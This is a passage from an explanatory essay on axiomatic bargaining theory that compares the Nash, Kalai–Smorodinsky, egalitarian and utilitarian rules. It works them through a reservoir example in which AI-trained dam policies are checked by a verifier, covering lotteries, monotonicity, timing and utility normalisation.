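The egalitarian rule can give up gains that would harm nobody. Suppose a rowing club joins the talks, and any of the three policies would keep the lake deep enough for it with probability 0.3, while the present schedule never does. The smallest gain then can't exceed 0.3. Requiring strictly equal gains would limit the fishery and the farms to 0.3 as well, even if the operators had to waste water to do it. Maximising the smallest gain doesn't require this waste, but it leaves a tie between all the outcomes in which the fishery and the farms each gain at least 0.3.

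The lexicographic refinement breaks such ties by listing each outcome's gains from smallest to largest and preferring the list with the larger first entry. If the first entries are equal, it compares the second, and so on. Here every tied list starts with the club's 0.3, so the rule compares the second entries and gives the fishery and the farms 0.429 each, as before.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem with three or more parties. Any of the three policies gives the club its best possible result, but the fishery and the farms can't both get more than 57 per cent of theirs. Equal fractions would cut the club to 57 per cent without benefiting anyone. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to any number of parties by applying the dictionary order to the fractions. In the example, the club keeps its 0.3, the fishery its 0.571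 and the farms their 0.343.

### The weights inside the Nash solution

Allowing lotteries makes the feasible set convex, so any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities. The Nash outcome maximises the sum in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain at that outcome. In the reservoir example, the fishery's weight is 1/0.5 = 2 and the farms' is 1/0.4 = 2.5. With these weights, Split scores 2 × 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 2, Release also scores 2, and Store scores 1.5.

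Nash used this fact in his proof. Dividing each party's gains by what it gets at the Nash outcome turns that outcome into (1, 1), with a sum of 2. No other feasible outcome can then have a larger sum. If some policy had rescaled gains of (3, 0), for example, a lottery that picked it 10 per cent of the time and the Nash outcome otherwise would give (1.2, 0.9). The product would be 1.08, which is higher than the product of 1 at (1, 1), so (1, 1) could not be the Nash outcome.

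But the weights alone don't identify the Nash outcome, because Release also scores 2, as does every lottery between Release and Split. Engineers who trained a controller to maximise 2 times the fishery's probability plus 2.5 times the farms' could end up with Release. They would also need to know the Nash outcome to calculate the weights.

The weights change with the options. Suppose the engineers find another policy that gives the fishery 0.75 and the farms 0.3. Its product is 0.225, so it replaces Split as the Nash solution, and the weights become 1.33 and 3.33. A point for the farms now counts 2.5 times as much as a point for the fishery, up from 1.25 times, although neither party's needs have changed. With this rule, nobody has to decide in advance how much the fishery matters compared with the farms. But nobody can defend the resulting weights as a judgement of how much each party matters,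 because they depend on which policies the engineers happened to find.

### Parties of unequal standing

Weighted Nash bargaining raises each gain to a power before multiplying. The rule maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ,

where the powers p₁ to pₙ add up to 1. Equal powers give the ordinary Nash solution. With unequal powers, the rule satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, which requires equal treatment of parties in equal positions.

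If the fishery has two-thirds of the weight and the farms one-third, the best outcome is a lottery that picks Release a third of the time and Split otherwise. It gives the fishery 0.667 and the farms 0.267. If the fishery has a quarter of the weight and the farms three-quarters, the best lottery mixes Split with Store and gives them 0.375 and 0.45. At any fishery weight between a third and a half, the rule picks plain Split, so the farms could have twice the fishery's weight and get no more water than they would with equal weights. This happens because the line bends at Split. Past that point, the farms gain only 0.4 of a point for each point the fishery loses, so a moderate increase in their weight doesn't change the choice.

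Kıbrıs interprets the powers as bargaining power, but what that means depends on how the rule is used. When it is used to predict what negotiators will agree on, as Nash intended and as Wolpert and Bono used it, the powers describe how strong each side is, and an analyst would estimate them from behaviour. An arbitrator using the rule to choose an outcome would instead need powers that express how much each side ought to count. The water authority would need powers of this second kind, and a deliberative council could set them, as Bachmann and colleagues propose for groups of stakeholders. The powers can also be read as headcounts, since a weight of two-thirds for the fishery has the same effect as two identical fisheries bargaining with one farm association.

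The other rules can also treat parties unequally. The utilitarian rule can use a weighted sum, and the egalitarian rule can use Kalai's fixed ratios.

### Lotteries, and what remains without them

A lottery's total utility is the average of its policies' totals, so it can't exceed the total of the best policy in it. The utilitarian rule therefore never needs to choose a lottery, although one may tie with the best policy. If the inputs are worst-case guarantees, the rule may need a lottery, because a lottery's guarantee can be higher than the average of its policies' guarantees.

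The other three rules (Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian) can strictly prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes. Release and Store both have a Nash product of 0, but a fair coin toss between them has a product of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A person who maximised expected utility and was indifferent between Release and Store would not care whether a coin decided between them, so these three rules break Harsanyi's condition on lotteries. Nash accepted this, writing that a fair bargain might be an agreement to use chance to decide who gains. People who share his view will prefer the coin toss because it gives each party a chance. Harsanyi's condition counts only how the group values the possible results, and both of those leave someone with nothing.

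The rules' choices also depend on the parties' attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff t, from 0 to 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate is averse to risk, with a utility equal to the square root of t, the tariff falls to 0.33 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under the other two. The utilitarian rule, which was indifferent between all tariffs in the first case, now sets it at 0.25. Kıbrıs reports that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules in general, a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. If the fishery reports its need for water as a curve, a curve that shows more aversion to risk can therefore leave it with less water.

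A regulator might refuse to certify a controller chosen by lottery. In the reservoir example, this wouldn't change the Nash solution, which is already a single policy, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules could no longer choose their lotteries. If these two rules required exact equality, they would have to choose the present schedule, the only remaining option that treats both parties equally, because neither gains anything. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead maximises the smallest fraction and the egalitarian rule the smallest gain, both pick Split, where the smaller fraction is 0.5 and the smaller gain is 0.4.

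Without lotteries, the Nash solution may not be unique. If another policy gave the fishery 0.4 and the farms 0.5, its product of 0.2 would tie with Split's. With lotteries, a coin toss between the two would beat both, giving each party 0.45 and a product of 0.2025. *Proportional Nash solutions* proposes using the idea behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to exclude some of the tied options. Comparing fractions would favour Split here, because its smaller fraction is 0.5 and the other policy's is 0.4.

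Losing lotteries matters most when there is no compromise policy. If the authority had only Release and Store and couldn't toss a coin, the smallest gain, the smallest fraction and the product would all be 0 under both policies and under the present schedule. The lexicographic egalitarian rule would choose Release, because the fishery's gain of 1 is larger than the farms' 0.6. The lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still rank Release and Store equally, because each gives one party its largest possible gain and the other no gain.

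## Which axioms separate the rules?

The probabilities in the reservoir example do not determine which of the four rules makes the right choice. Since the 1950s, economists have mostly approached the question by writing down properties that a rule ought to have, called axioms, and working out which rules have them. Kıbrıs treats an axiom as just a property of a rule, rather than a self-evident truth, and notes that different negotiations may call for different axioms. The water authority, for example, needs a rule that works with a changing list of policies, because its engineers keep finding new ones and its verifier keeps rejecting old ones.

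### Nash's four axioms

Nash required the following of a rule for two parties:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties changes neither the feasible set nor the disagreement point, both get the same gain.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant, or shifting them, does not change the policy that the rule picks.
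- Contraction independence: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the outcome that the rule picked, the rule picks it again.

Nash numbered only three of these conditions. Scale invariance was already part of his theory of utility, in which a party's preferences determine its utility function except for the choice of zero and unit. He took symmetry to describe bargainers with equal skill, whereas an arbitrator would take it as a duty to treat parties in equal positions equally.

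### The uniqueness proof

The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The reservoir example shows why. For any rule that satisfies them, we can divide each party's gains by its gain at Split, as before. Split becomes (1, 1), Release (2, 0) and Store (0, 1.5), and no feasible outcome has gains that sum to more than 2.

Now imagine another dam that can deliver any pair of non-negative gains that sum to at most 2. On the graph, its options form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Swapping the parties leaves the triangle unchanged, so by symmetry the rule must give both the same gain, and by efficiency it must pick (1, 1). The real dam's options all lie inside the triangle, and (1, 1) is one of them. Going from the imaginary dam to the real one removes only options that the rule did not pick, so by contraction independence it still picks (1, 1). Scale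 invariance lets us undo the division, which turns (1, 1) back into (0.5, 0.4), the numbers for Split. The same steps work for any feasible set. Nash drew a large square instead of a triangle to also enclose outcomes that leave a party below its fallback.

Every axiom is necessary for the proof. A rule that always keeps the present schedule satisfies all of them except efficiency, and the weighted Nash rules satisfy all except symmetry. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules fail scale invariance, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails contraction independence.

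The imaginary dam is the easiest step to dispute. In the original units, its corner at (0, 2) gives the farms a probability of 0.8, but no real policy gives them more than 0.6. Contraction independence treats that difference as irrelevant to what the farms should get. The step also assumes that a rule must depend only on utilities, so a real dam and an imaginary one with the same utilities must get the same answer. Economists call this assumption welfarism, and all four rules share it. De Clippel (2009) restated Nash's axioms in terms of actual outcomes in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*. To recover the uniqueness result, he had to add the condition that preferences over options nobody can have should not affect the choice.

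### When an option disappears

Suppose the verifier finds that Release carries too high a risk of flooding, and the authority bans it. The Nash solution is still Split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because the most the fishery can get falls from 1 to 0.5, while the farms' best remains 0.6. Giving each side the same fraction k of its best now means 0.5k for the fishery and 0.6k for the farms, and on the line between Store and Split this gives k = 0.75. The authority would run Split three times in four and Store otherwise. The fishery's probability falls from 0.571 to 0.375, and the farms' rises from 0.343 to 0.45.

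Strictly speaking, this does not violate contraction independence, because the old Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery chose Release with probability one in seven, and the ban makes that lottery impossible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does violate the axiom under a partial ban. If the regulator caps the probability of Release at one in five, the old lottery is still available, but the fishery's highest possible payoff falls to 0.6, and the solution moves to 0.429 for each party.

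Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two rational people think an outcome is fair, they should also be willing to agree not to pursue some of the other options. That agreement leaves them with a smaller set of options, so the same outcome should be fair there too. The lecture notes *Bargaining* give a simpler intuition, that an outcome only becomes easier to justify when its competitors disappear. The axiom also has a practical advantage, because the list of feasible policies depends partly on where engineers draw its limits, and a rule that ignores unchosen options is less sensitive to those limits.

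The main objection concerns bans that hurt only one side. According to the survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Luce and Raiffa argued in 1957 that some contractions favour particular parties, who could then expect the outcome to shift towards them. After the ban on Release, for example, Split gives the fishery the most it could get but still gives the farms only two-thirds of their best, so the farms could fairly say that the fishery is no longer conceding anything. Nash expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953. The survey calls it "contraction independence" because the usual name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", implies that the lost options were irrelevant.

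The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, defended equal fractions. He described a bargain in which each party first claims the most it could get without driving the others away, and then concedes. Its relative concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up. He argued that no rational party will accept a larger relative concession than it could expect from an equally rational opponent, so the parties should make the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With all three policies available, each side gives up 43 per cent of its possible gain under that solution, whereas under Split the fishery gives up 50 per cent and the farms 33 per cent.

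But a different way of measuring concessions supports Nash. The economist Frederik Zeuthen asked how large a risk of breakdown each side would accept rather than take the other's offer. Suppose the fishery proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and the farms propose Split. The fishery can have 0.5 for certain or hold out for 0.571, so holding out is worthwhile only if the risk of breakdown is below one in eight. The farms can have 0.343 for certain or hold out for 0.4, which is worthwhile if the risk is below one in seven. The farms would accept the larger risk, so by Zeuthen's reasoning the fishery should give way. The side that proposes the outcome with the larger product of gains would always accept the larger risk.

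The two arguments differ on whether an opening claim should count. Under Gauthier's approach, the fishery's share depends on Release, which the farms have no reason to sign because it leaves them with nothing. His argument is therefore weak as a prediction of what hard bargainers would do. It is stronger as a view about fairness, since people often judge a compromise by how far each side has moved.

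The axiom also has weaker versions. One applies only when removing options leaves the ideal point unchanged, and Peitler (2023) notes in *Rational Bargaining* that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy it. Imai used a version of this kind, together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a form of monotonicity, to single out the lexicographic form of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for any number of parties.

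### When a new option appears

Suppose the engineers find a new policy, Timed, which releases water in short pulses. It meets the fishery's requirement with probability 0.8 and the farms' with probability 0.3. For each probability the fishery can get, the highest probability available to the farms is now at least what it was before. At 0.8, for instance, it rises from 0.16 to 0.3. Split is no longer efficient, because a lottery that picks Timed with probability 5/8 and Store otherwise gives the fishery the same 0.5 and the farms more, 0.4125.

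The Nash solution nevertheless moves to Timed, whose product is 0.24, and the farms' probability falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The rule compares percentage changes, and going from Split to Timed raises the fishery's gain by 60 per cent and cuts the farms' by 25 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to a lottery between Timed and Store that gives the fishery 0.615 and the farms 0.369, so both do better than before.

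Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with an axiom that rules out the farms' loss. Individual monotonicity requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows and the other parties' ideal utilities stay the same. Together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, it singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties. Roth later pointed out that a weaker condition is enough: nobody loses when the feasible set grows and the whole ideal point stays the same. Timed leaves the ideal point at (1, 0.6), so the Nash solution fails even the weaker condition.

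Kıbrıs gives a proof that starts from a small set and adds options, the reverse of Nash's. Dividing the farms' utilities by 0.6 gives both parties an ideal of 1 and makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome for the original three policies (4/7, 4/7). Suppose a hypothetical dam offers only this outcome, (1, 0), (0, 1), the disagreement point and the lotteries among them. This set is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms picks (4/7, 4/7). The real dam also offers Split, but the ideals are the same, so by individual monotonicity neither party may end up with less than 4/7. No feasible outcome gives either party more without giving the other less, so the rule must still pick (4/7, 4/7).

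The protection is limited because it depends on the other parties' ideals. If the authority had started with Store and Split and discovered Release later, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have moved from (0.375, 0.45) to (0.571, 0.343). The farms would have lost because the fishery's ideal would have risen. Strong monotonicity rules this out too, since it requires that no party lose when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to the ideals.

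Only the egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and the condition that adding a constant to a party's utilities does not affect the choice. This follows from Kalai's 1977 paper on proportional solutions, and a similar proof works in the reservoir example. The proof starts with a square of options in which each party can get anything from 0 to 3/7. By symmetry and weak efficiency, the rule picks the corner (3/7, 3/7). The actual feasible set contains this square, assuming the operators can always waste water. By strong monotonicity, adding the remaining options cannot hurt either party. No feasible option improves on the corner for one party without hurting the other, so the rule must still pick the corner. When Timed is added, the egalitarian outcome rises from 0.429 to 0.436 for each party.

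Weak efficiency only guarantees that no other outcome is better for everybody, and a stronger guarantee can conflict with strong monotonicity. Suppose the only available policy gave the fishery 1 and the farms 0.3. The strict egalitarian rule would hold both parties to 0.3, while the lexicographic version would avoid that waste by letting the fishery keep its 1. If the engineers then found a policy that gave each party 0.5, the lexicographic rule would switch to it and the fishery would lose half its probability. Strong monotonicity forbids such a loss when options are added, so satisfying it can mean wasting water.

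The egalitarian solution also has an advantage when the dam's options improve over time. The parties can adopt the egalitarian outcome now and use it as their new fallback if a better policy is discovered. Starting from 0.429 each, they would share the gains from Timed equally and reach 0.436, the same outcome as if they had known about Timed from the start. Kalai called this property step-by-step negotiations. The Nash solution lacks it. If the parties had adopted Split and used it as their fallback, the Nash solution would give them (0.517, 0.406) after the discovery of Timed, compared with (0.8, 0.3) if they had bargained from scratch. Resetting the fallback protects the farms, but the fishery then gains almost nothing from a policy that could have raised its probability by 0.3.

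*Redundancy of Additional Alternatives and Solutions to Bargaining Problems* (Lahiri, 1989) proposes another axiom about added options as a compromise between accepting and rejecting contraction independence. Kalai's proportional solution satisfies this axiom, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies a weaker version, and the Nash solution satisfies neither version.

### Agreeing before or after uncertainty resolves

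None of the axioms so far singles out the utilitarian rule. It is efficient, treats the parties alike and satisfies contraction independence, but it fails even the weaker form of monotonicity. When Timed becomes available, the rule switches to it from Release because the total rises from 1 to 1.1, but the fishery falls from 1 to 0.8. The utilitarian rule is distinguished by a property concerning when the parties agree.

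Suppose snow falls early or late with equal probability, and the authority has two policies in each case. After early snow, one policy gives the fishery 1 and the farms 0, and the other gives them 0 and 0.6. After late snow, one gives them 0.6 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. If the parties wait for the snow and then apply the egalitarian rule, each gets 0.375 in both cases. If they instead apply the rule to whole plans in advance, it picks the plan that favours the fishery after early snow and the farms after late snow, and each expects 0.5.

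The order of adding and averaging does not affect a sum, so the utilitarian rule picks the same plan either way. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this into an axiom called linearity. For two equally likely feasible sets S and T, it reads

f(½S + ½T) = ½f(S) + ½f(T),

where ½S + ½T contains the expected utilities of every plan that names one outcome from S and one from T. Myerson proved that an efficient rule with this property must be utilitarian. Linearity does not fix the weights, since any weighted sum with constant weights passes the same test. Symmetry makes them equal.

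A weaker axiom, concavity, requires only that no party does worse by agreeing early. By Myerson's other theorem, an efficient rule that satisfies concavity and contraction independence must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The Nash solution is neither, but it is efficient and satisfies contraction independence, so it must violate concavity in some cases. One such case is when the climate is equally likely to turn out dry or wet, some policy is certain to satisfy both parties in the wet climate, and no agreement still means 0 for both. If the parties wait, the Nash solution selects Split in the dry climate and the policy that satisfies both in the wet one, so the fishery expects 0.75 and the farms 0.7. If they agree beforehand, it plans to run Release one time in four in the dry climate, so the fishery expects 0.8125 and the farms 0.65. The farms do worse by agreeing early because the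 prospect of a wet climate raises their expected gain proportionally more than the fishery's, which makes a small loss to them a smaller percentage of that gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also violates concavity here, giving the farms 0.65 if the parties agree early and 0.671 if they wait.

Under either of these rules, the farms would try to delay the talks until they had seen a climate forecast, and the fishery would want to sign today. Guaranteed-safe AI tends to lead to early agreement, because a policy covers every situation the system may face and the verifier checks the whole policy before anyone runs it. If the parties insist on a right to renegotiate after each forecast, the timing can change who gets the water, unless they use the utilitarian rule.

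The same idea leads to relative utilitarianism, which sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its ideal, then maximises the sum. These rescaled utilities are the fractions that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises. In the original example, relative utilitarianism picks Split, which totals 0.5 + 0.667, over Release and Store, which each total 1. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives the rule by replacing contraction independence with a weak form of linearity and keeping Nash's other three axioms.

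Peitler derives both versions of the utilitarian rule without assuming that the parties can use lotteries. The central axiom is that an optimal choice should remain optimal when lotteries are allowed. Together with some standard axioms, including the weak form of contraction independence, this gives relative utilitarianism. Peitler obtains the plain sum by dropping scale invariance and requiring full contraction independence.

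Anyone who thinks a coin toss is the fair way to allocate an indivisible item will reject that axiom. Peitler replies that much of a coin toss's appeal comes from things the theory should set aside, such as the pleasure of taking part in an open procedure, the need to break ties, and the fear of a biased arbitrator. Fairness could instead mean giving every party equal consideration. In support, Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But one party in those disputes may have had the better legal case, so the figure is weak evidence about how to divide water between two parties with equally good claims.

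### What the axioms mean for a policy search

For an AI developer, the feasible set grows when training finds a useful policy and shrinks when the verifier rejects one. The two events affect the four rules as follows (each pair gives the fishery's probability and then the farms'):

| Rule | Original policies | After a ban on Release | After the discovery of Timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.3) |
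| Nash | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.571, 0.343) | (0.375, 0.45) | (0.615, 0.369) |
| Egalitarian | (0.429, 0.429) | (0.429, 0.429) | (0.436, 0.436) |

Contraction independence saves the engineers work. Under the Nash solution, once the verifier has cleared Split, they need not settle whether Release is safe, because the answer cannot change the choice. They can also test new policies quickly. Split implies weights of 2 for the fishery and 2.5 for the farms, and a new policy can replace the Nash outcome, or become part of a lottery that does, only if its weighted sum exceeds 2. Timed scores 2.35, so it affects the choice. A policy that gave the farms 0.75 and the fishery nothing would score 1.875, so the engineers could ignore it.

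They could not ignore it under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The best the farms could get would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, and the outcome would shift to 0.516 for the fishery and 0.387 for the farms. The rule requires an accurate figure for the best each party could get, so someone must search separately for each party, even among policies that nobody expects to run. The parties also have a reason to influence those searches. The fishery would pay for research into extreme river-first policies, and the farms would press the verifier to reject them.

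Monotonicity removes a different incentive, to hide discoveries. If the farms' own engineers found Timed, the farms would gain by hiding it under the Nash solution, because disclosure would cut their probability from 0.4 to 0.3. Under the utilitarian rule, the fishery would hide it, because disclosure would cut its probability from 1 to 0.8. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both sides gain from disclosing Timed, although the farms would still hide a policy that mainly raised the fishery's ideal. Only the egalitarian rule never gives anyone a reason to hide a policy. Under the other rules, the authority can reduce the problem by running the search itself and fixing a date after which new policies no longer reopen the agreement.

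None of these axioms depends on why an option is missing, and all four rules use the same utilities whatever the reason. If the authority bans Release because it would flood the town, it seems reasonable that the fishery should lose the bargaining position it drew from Release, as it does under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If Release is missing only because the computing budget ran out before anyone trained it, the same loss looks arbitrary, and it is an advantage that the Nash solution is unaffected. The authority could handle the difference by deciding, before the parties bargain, which kinds of missing policy should still count towards the ideal point.

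The table below shows which axioms each rule satisfies. The efficiency entry for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution holds for two parties, but with more parties it holds only for the lexicographic version.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak form only |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
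| Contraction independence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Concavity (no party loses by agreeing early) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Linearity (timing makes no difference) | Yes | No | No | No |

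## What happens when one party's utility scale is stretched?

The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary because a party's choices between lotteries don't fix it. The farms are indifferent between Split and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Store and a one-third chance of Release, because 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4. Doubling every figure gives 2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8, so they are still indifferent. Their other choices stay the same too, so nobody could tell from their behaviour which figures are the true ones.

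Suppose the farms reject the convention that guaranteed success scores 1 for both parties. They argue that a failed summer bankrupts families, while in a failed spring the fishery loses one year's young fish, so they submit their scores multiplied by 2, and later by 3. The table shows the resulting outcome under each rule, converted back into the original probabilities, with the fishery's first.

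| Farms' figures multiplied by | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.429, 0.429) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.571, 0.343) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.615, 0.308) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.571, 0.343) |
| 3 | (0, 0.6) | (0.706, 0.235) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.571, 0.343) |

If the farms multiply their figures by c, Release totals 1, Split 0.5 + 0.4c and Store 0.6c, so the utilitarian rule switches from Release to Split at c = 1.25 and from Split to Store at c = 2.5. Under the egalitarian rule, doubling the figures makes the farms look better off, and equalising the gains then takes water from them. The farms would therefore overstate their figures under the utilitarian rule and understate them under the egalitarian rule, where halving the figures would raise their probability from 0.429 to 0.5.

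Under the Nash solution, doubling the farms' gains doubles the product for every option, so the options' ranking stays the same. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the farms' gain and their largest possible gain both double, so the ratio between them stays the same. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) illustrates this property with two people sharing a cake, who should get the same slices whether they weigh it in kilograms or pounds. The comparison holds only in part, because kilograms convert into pounds at a known rate, which lets anyone check who got the bigger slice, but no such rate exists between the fishery's utilities and the farms'.

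### Normalising before adding

A utilitarian can respond by putting every party's utilities on a standard scale before adding them. The most common method is a version of relative utilitarianism that sets each party's worst option, rather than its fallback, to 0. In the reservoir example, this method still picks Split because it has the same effect as multiplying the farms' figures by 1.67, which is between the two switching points. Any factor the farms apply beforehand cancels out.

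Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule from axioms in 1999. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), they assumed a set of options wide enough to include the best and worst that could happen to each person. Without that assumption, an option that nobody wants can change the result, as Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951. Suppose the engineers' list also contains a faulty policy, Spill, which does nothing for the fish and floods the fields. The farms rate it at −0.6, so their scale now runs from −0.6 to 0.6, and Store scores 1 for them, Split 0.83 and Release 0.5. Adding the fishery's scores gives 1 for Store, 1.33 for Split and 1.5 for Release. The authority would switch from Split to Release because of a policy that neither party prefers to any other on the list.

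*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives two versions of the rule. One normalises over the menu (the options available now) and the other over every option possible in the setting. In the dam example, the farms' best probability over the three dry-climate policies is 0.6, and the rule picks Split. If the possible options include those of a wet year, when the farms can be certain of their water, their best probability is 1. The normalised figures then equal the original probabilities, and the rule picks Release.

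Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, because a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together. They recommend the wider version for governments, whose successive decisions should be consistent with one another. The water authority is in both positions. For bargaining, they also drop every option that leaves someone worse off than the fallback, which would remove Spill from the list.

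Variance normalisation rescales each party's utilities so that their variance over all the options is 1, instead of using only the extremes. Over the three policies, this makes a point for the farms count 1.64 times as much as a point for the fishery, and the sum again favours Split. But the ratio depends on how many versions of each policy the engineers happen to list. A hundred near-copies of Store would raise it to 1.77. The change is too small to matter here, and 0-to-1 normalisation avoids it.

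Both methods can also ignore the fallback. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but may still have reason to cooperate. He prefers a bargaining solution to variance normalisation for choosing their compromise, because variance normalisation could leave some agents worse off than with no compromise. At the dam, if a court had guaranteed the farms a probability of 0.45, the variance-normalised sum would still pick Split and leave them with 0.4.

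### Vital and mild interests

Normalising utilities gives each party the same distance between its best and worst options. This seems fair when the parties have similar amounts at stake, but it can work very badly when they don't. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that researchers routinely assume normalised utilities, and asks what justifies this when people's real utilities are not normalised.

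Peitler and Schlag take an example from the economist David Pearce, in which someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options, normalisation gives x a score of 1 from each of the four children and y a score of 1 from the fifth, so x wins by four to one. The wider version avoids this by including possible options in which one of the other children dies. Each child's scale then runs down to death, so the extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and y wins.

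The scale-invariant bargaining solutions have the same weakness. Suppose that without an agreement the four children get 1,000 toys and the fifth dies, and that lotteries are allowed. If x has probability p, each of the four gains in proportion to p and the fifth in proportion to 1 − p. The Nash solution maximises p⁴(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8, so the fifth child dies four times out of five. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives p = 0.5.

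The fallback can change this. If the four children would get no toys without an agreement, and every toy counts the same, their gains are 1,000 under y and 1,001 under x. The Nash solution then chooses y with certainty, because it is never worth risking the fifth child's whole gain to increase the others' gains by a thousandth. So the Nash solution does respond to intensity, but only by comparing what a party stands to gain on one point with its total gain from the agreement. Stakeholders who bargain over many requirements at once will reveal which ones they care about most, but if each has only one requirement, the rule has nothing to compare it with.

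This matters for safety in cases like the flood and the rowing club, where both the sum and the product were higher with a 1 per cent risk of a fatal flood than with a 2 per cent risk of noise. The authority can correct this under the utilitarian rule by multiplying the town's figures by any number above 2, but no multiplier, however large, changes the result under the Nash solution.

### Comparing one party's gain with another's

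Many economists have treated comparisons of this kind as meaningless because a party's choices are compatible with any scale for its utility. No observation of those choices could confirm that the farms' loss is twice the fishery's. A party asked to supply its own scaling factor also has a reason to lie. *Efficiency, durability and ordinality in 2-person bargaining with incomplete information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) identifies a related limit for two parties who each know their own fallback but not the other's, and who both know that failing to agree would be wasteful. If the efficient outcomes form a straight line, any procedure that always ends efficiently must ignore the fallbacks, so what each party can expect cannot depend on how intense its preferences are.

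Yet the authority can't choose a policy without acting as if it had compared the parties' utilities. Someone who adds up utilities would choose Split over Release and Store only if they counted a point for the farms as worth between 1.25 and 2.5 times a point for the fishery. A regulator who allows a 2 per cent chance of noise but only a one-in-a-million chance of a flood has also compared the club with the town, and few people would call that comparison meaningless. The regulator's comparison relies on facts about drowning and noise that everyone can examine, which are a better basis than the parties' own figures.

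Money is another possible common unit. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice could exchange a pile of 100 tokens for $1, while Bob could exchange it for $1 billion. It explains that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions split the pile equally because standardised utilities don't distinguish someone who measures in bigger numbers from someone who has more at stake. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her half the money, and the price she accepts shows that he values the tokens more. One commenter objected that utility remains private, and that agents value money too differently for such comparisons to be accurate.

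Peitler and Schlag add two problems. First, the result can depend on which good serves as money. Suppose one person values a sack of grain at three coins, another values a coin at two sacks, and we can give either a sack to the first person or two coins to the second. The first gift is worth more when measured in coins (3 versus 2), but the second is worth more when measured in grain (4 versus 1).

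The second problem arises when nobody makes the payments. In their example, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. The single price raises total consumer surplus from $71,250 to $82,500, but the students' surplus falls from $10,000 to $2,500 and they receive no compensation. With normalised utilities and equal numbers of students and adults, the separate prices score higher. A willingness-to-pay test for the dam would have the same flaw if the fishery were poor and the farms rich.

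### Curved scales

Scale invariance protects only against multiplying a party's utilities by a positive constant or shifting them all by the same amount. Many scores in AI, such as hand-made rewards and models fitted to people's comparisons of two answers, contain a curve that somebody chose for convenience. Changing the curve can change what the bargaining solutions choose, even if the ranking of outcomes stays the same. In an example from *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2014), two players share a cake. A's utility equals A's share, and B's utility is the square of B's share. The Nash solution gives B 66.7 per cent of the cake and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 61.8 per cent. Taking the square root of B's utility keeps B's ranking of the slices, but both solutions now split the cake equally.

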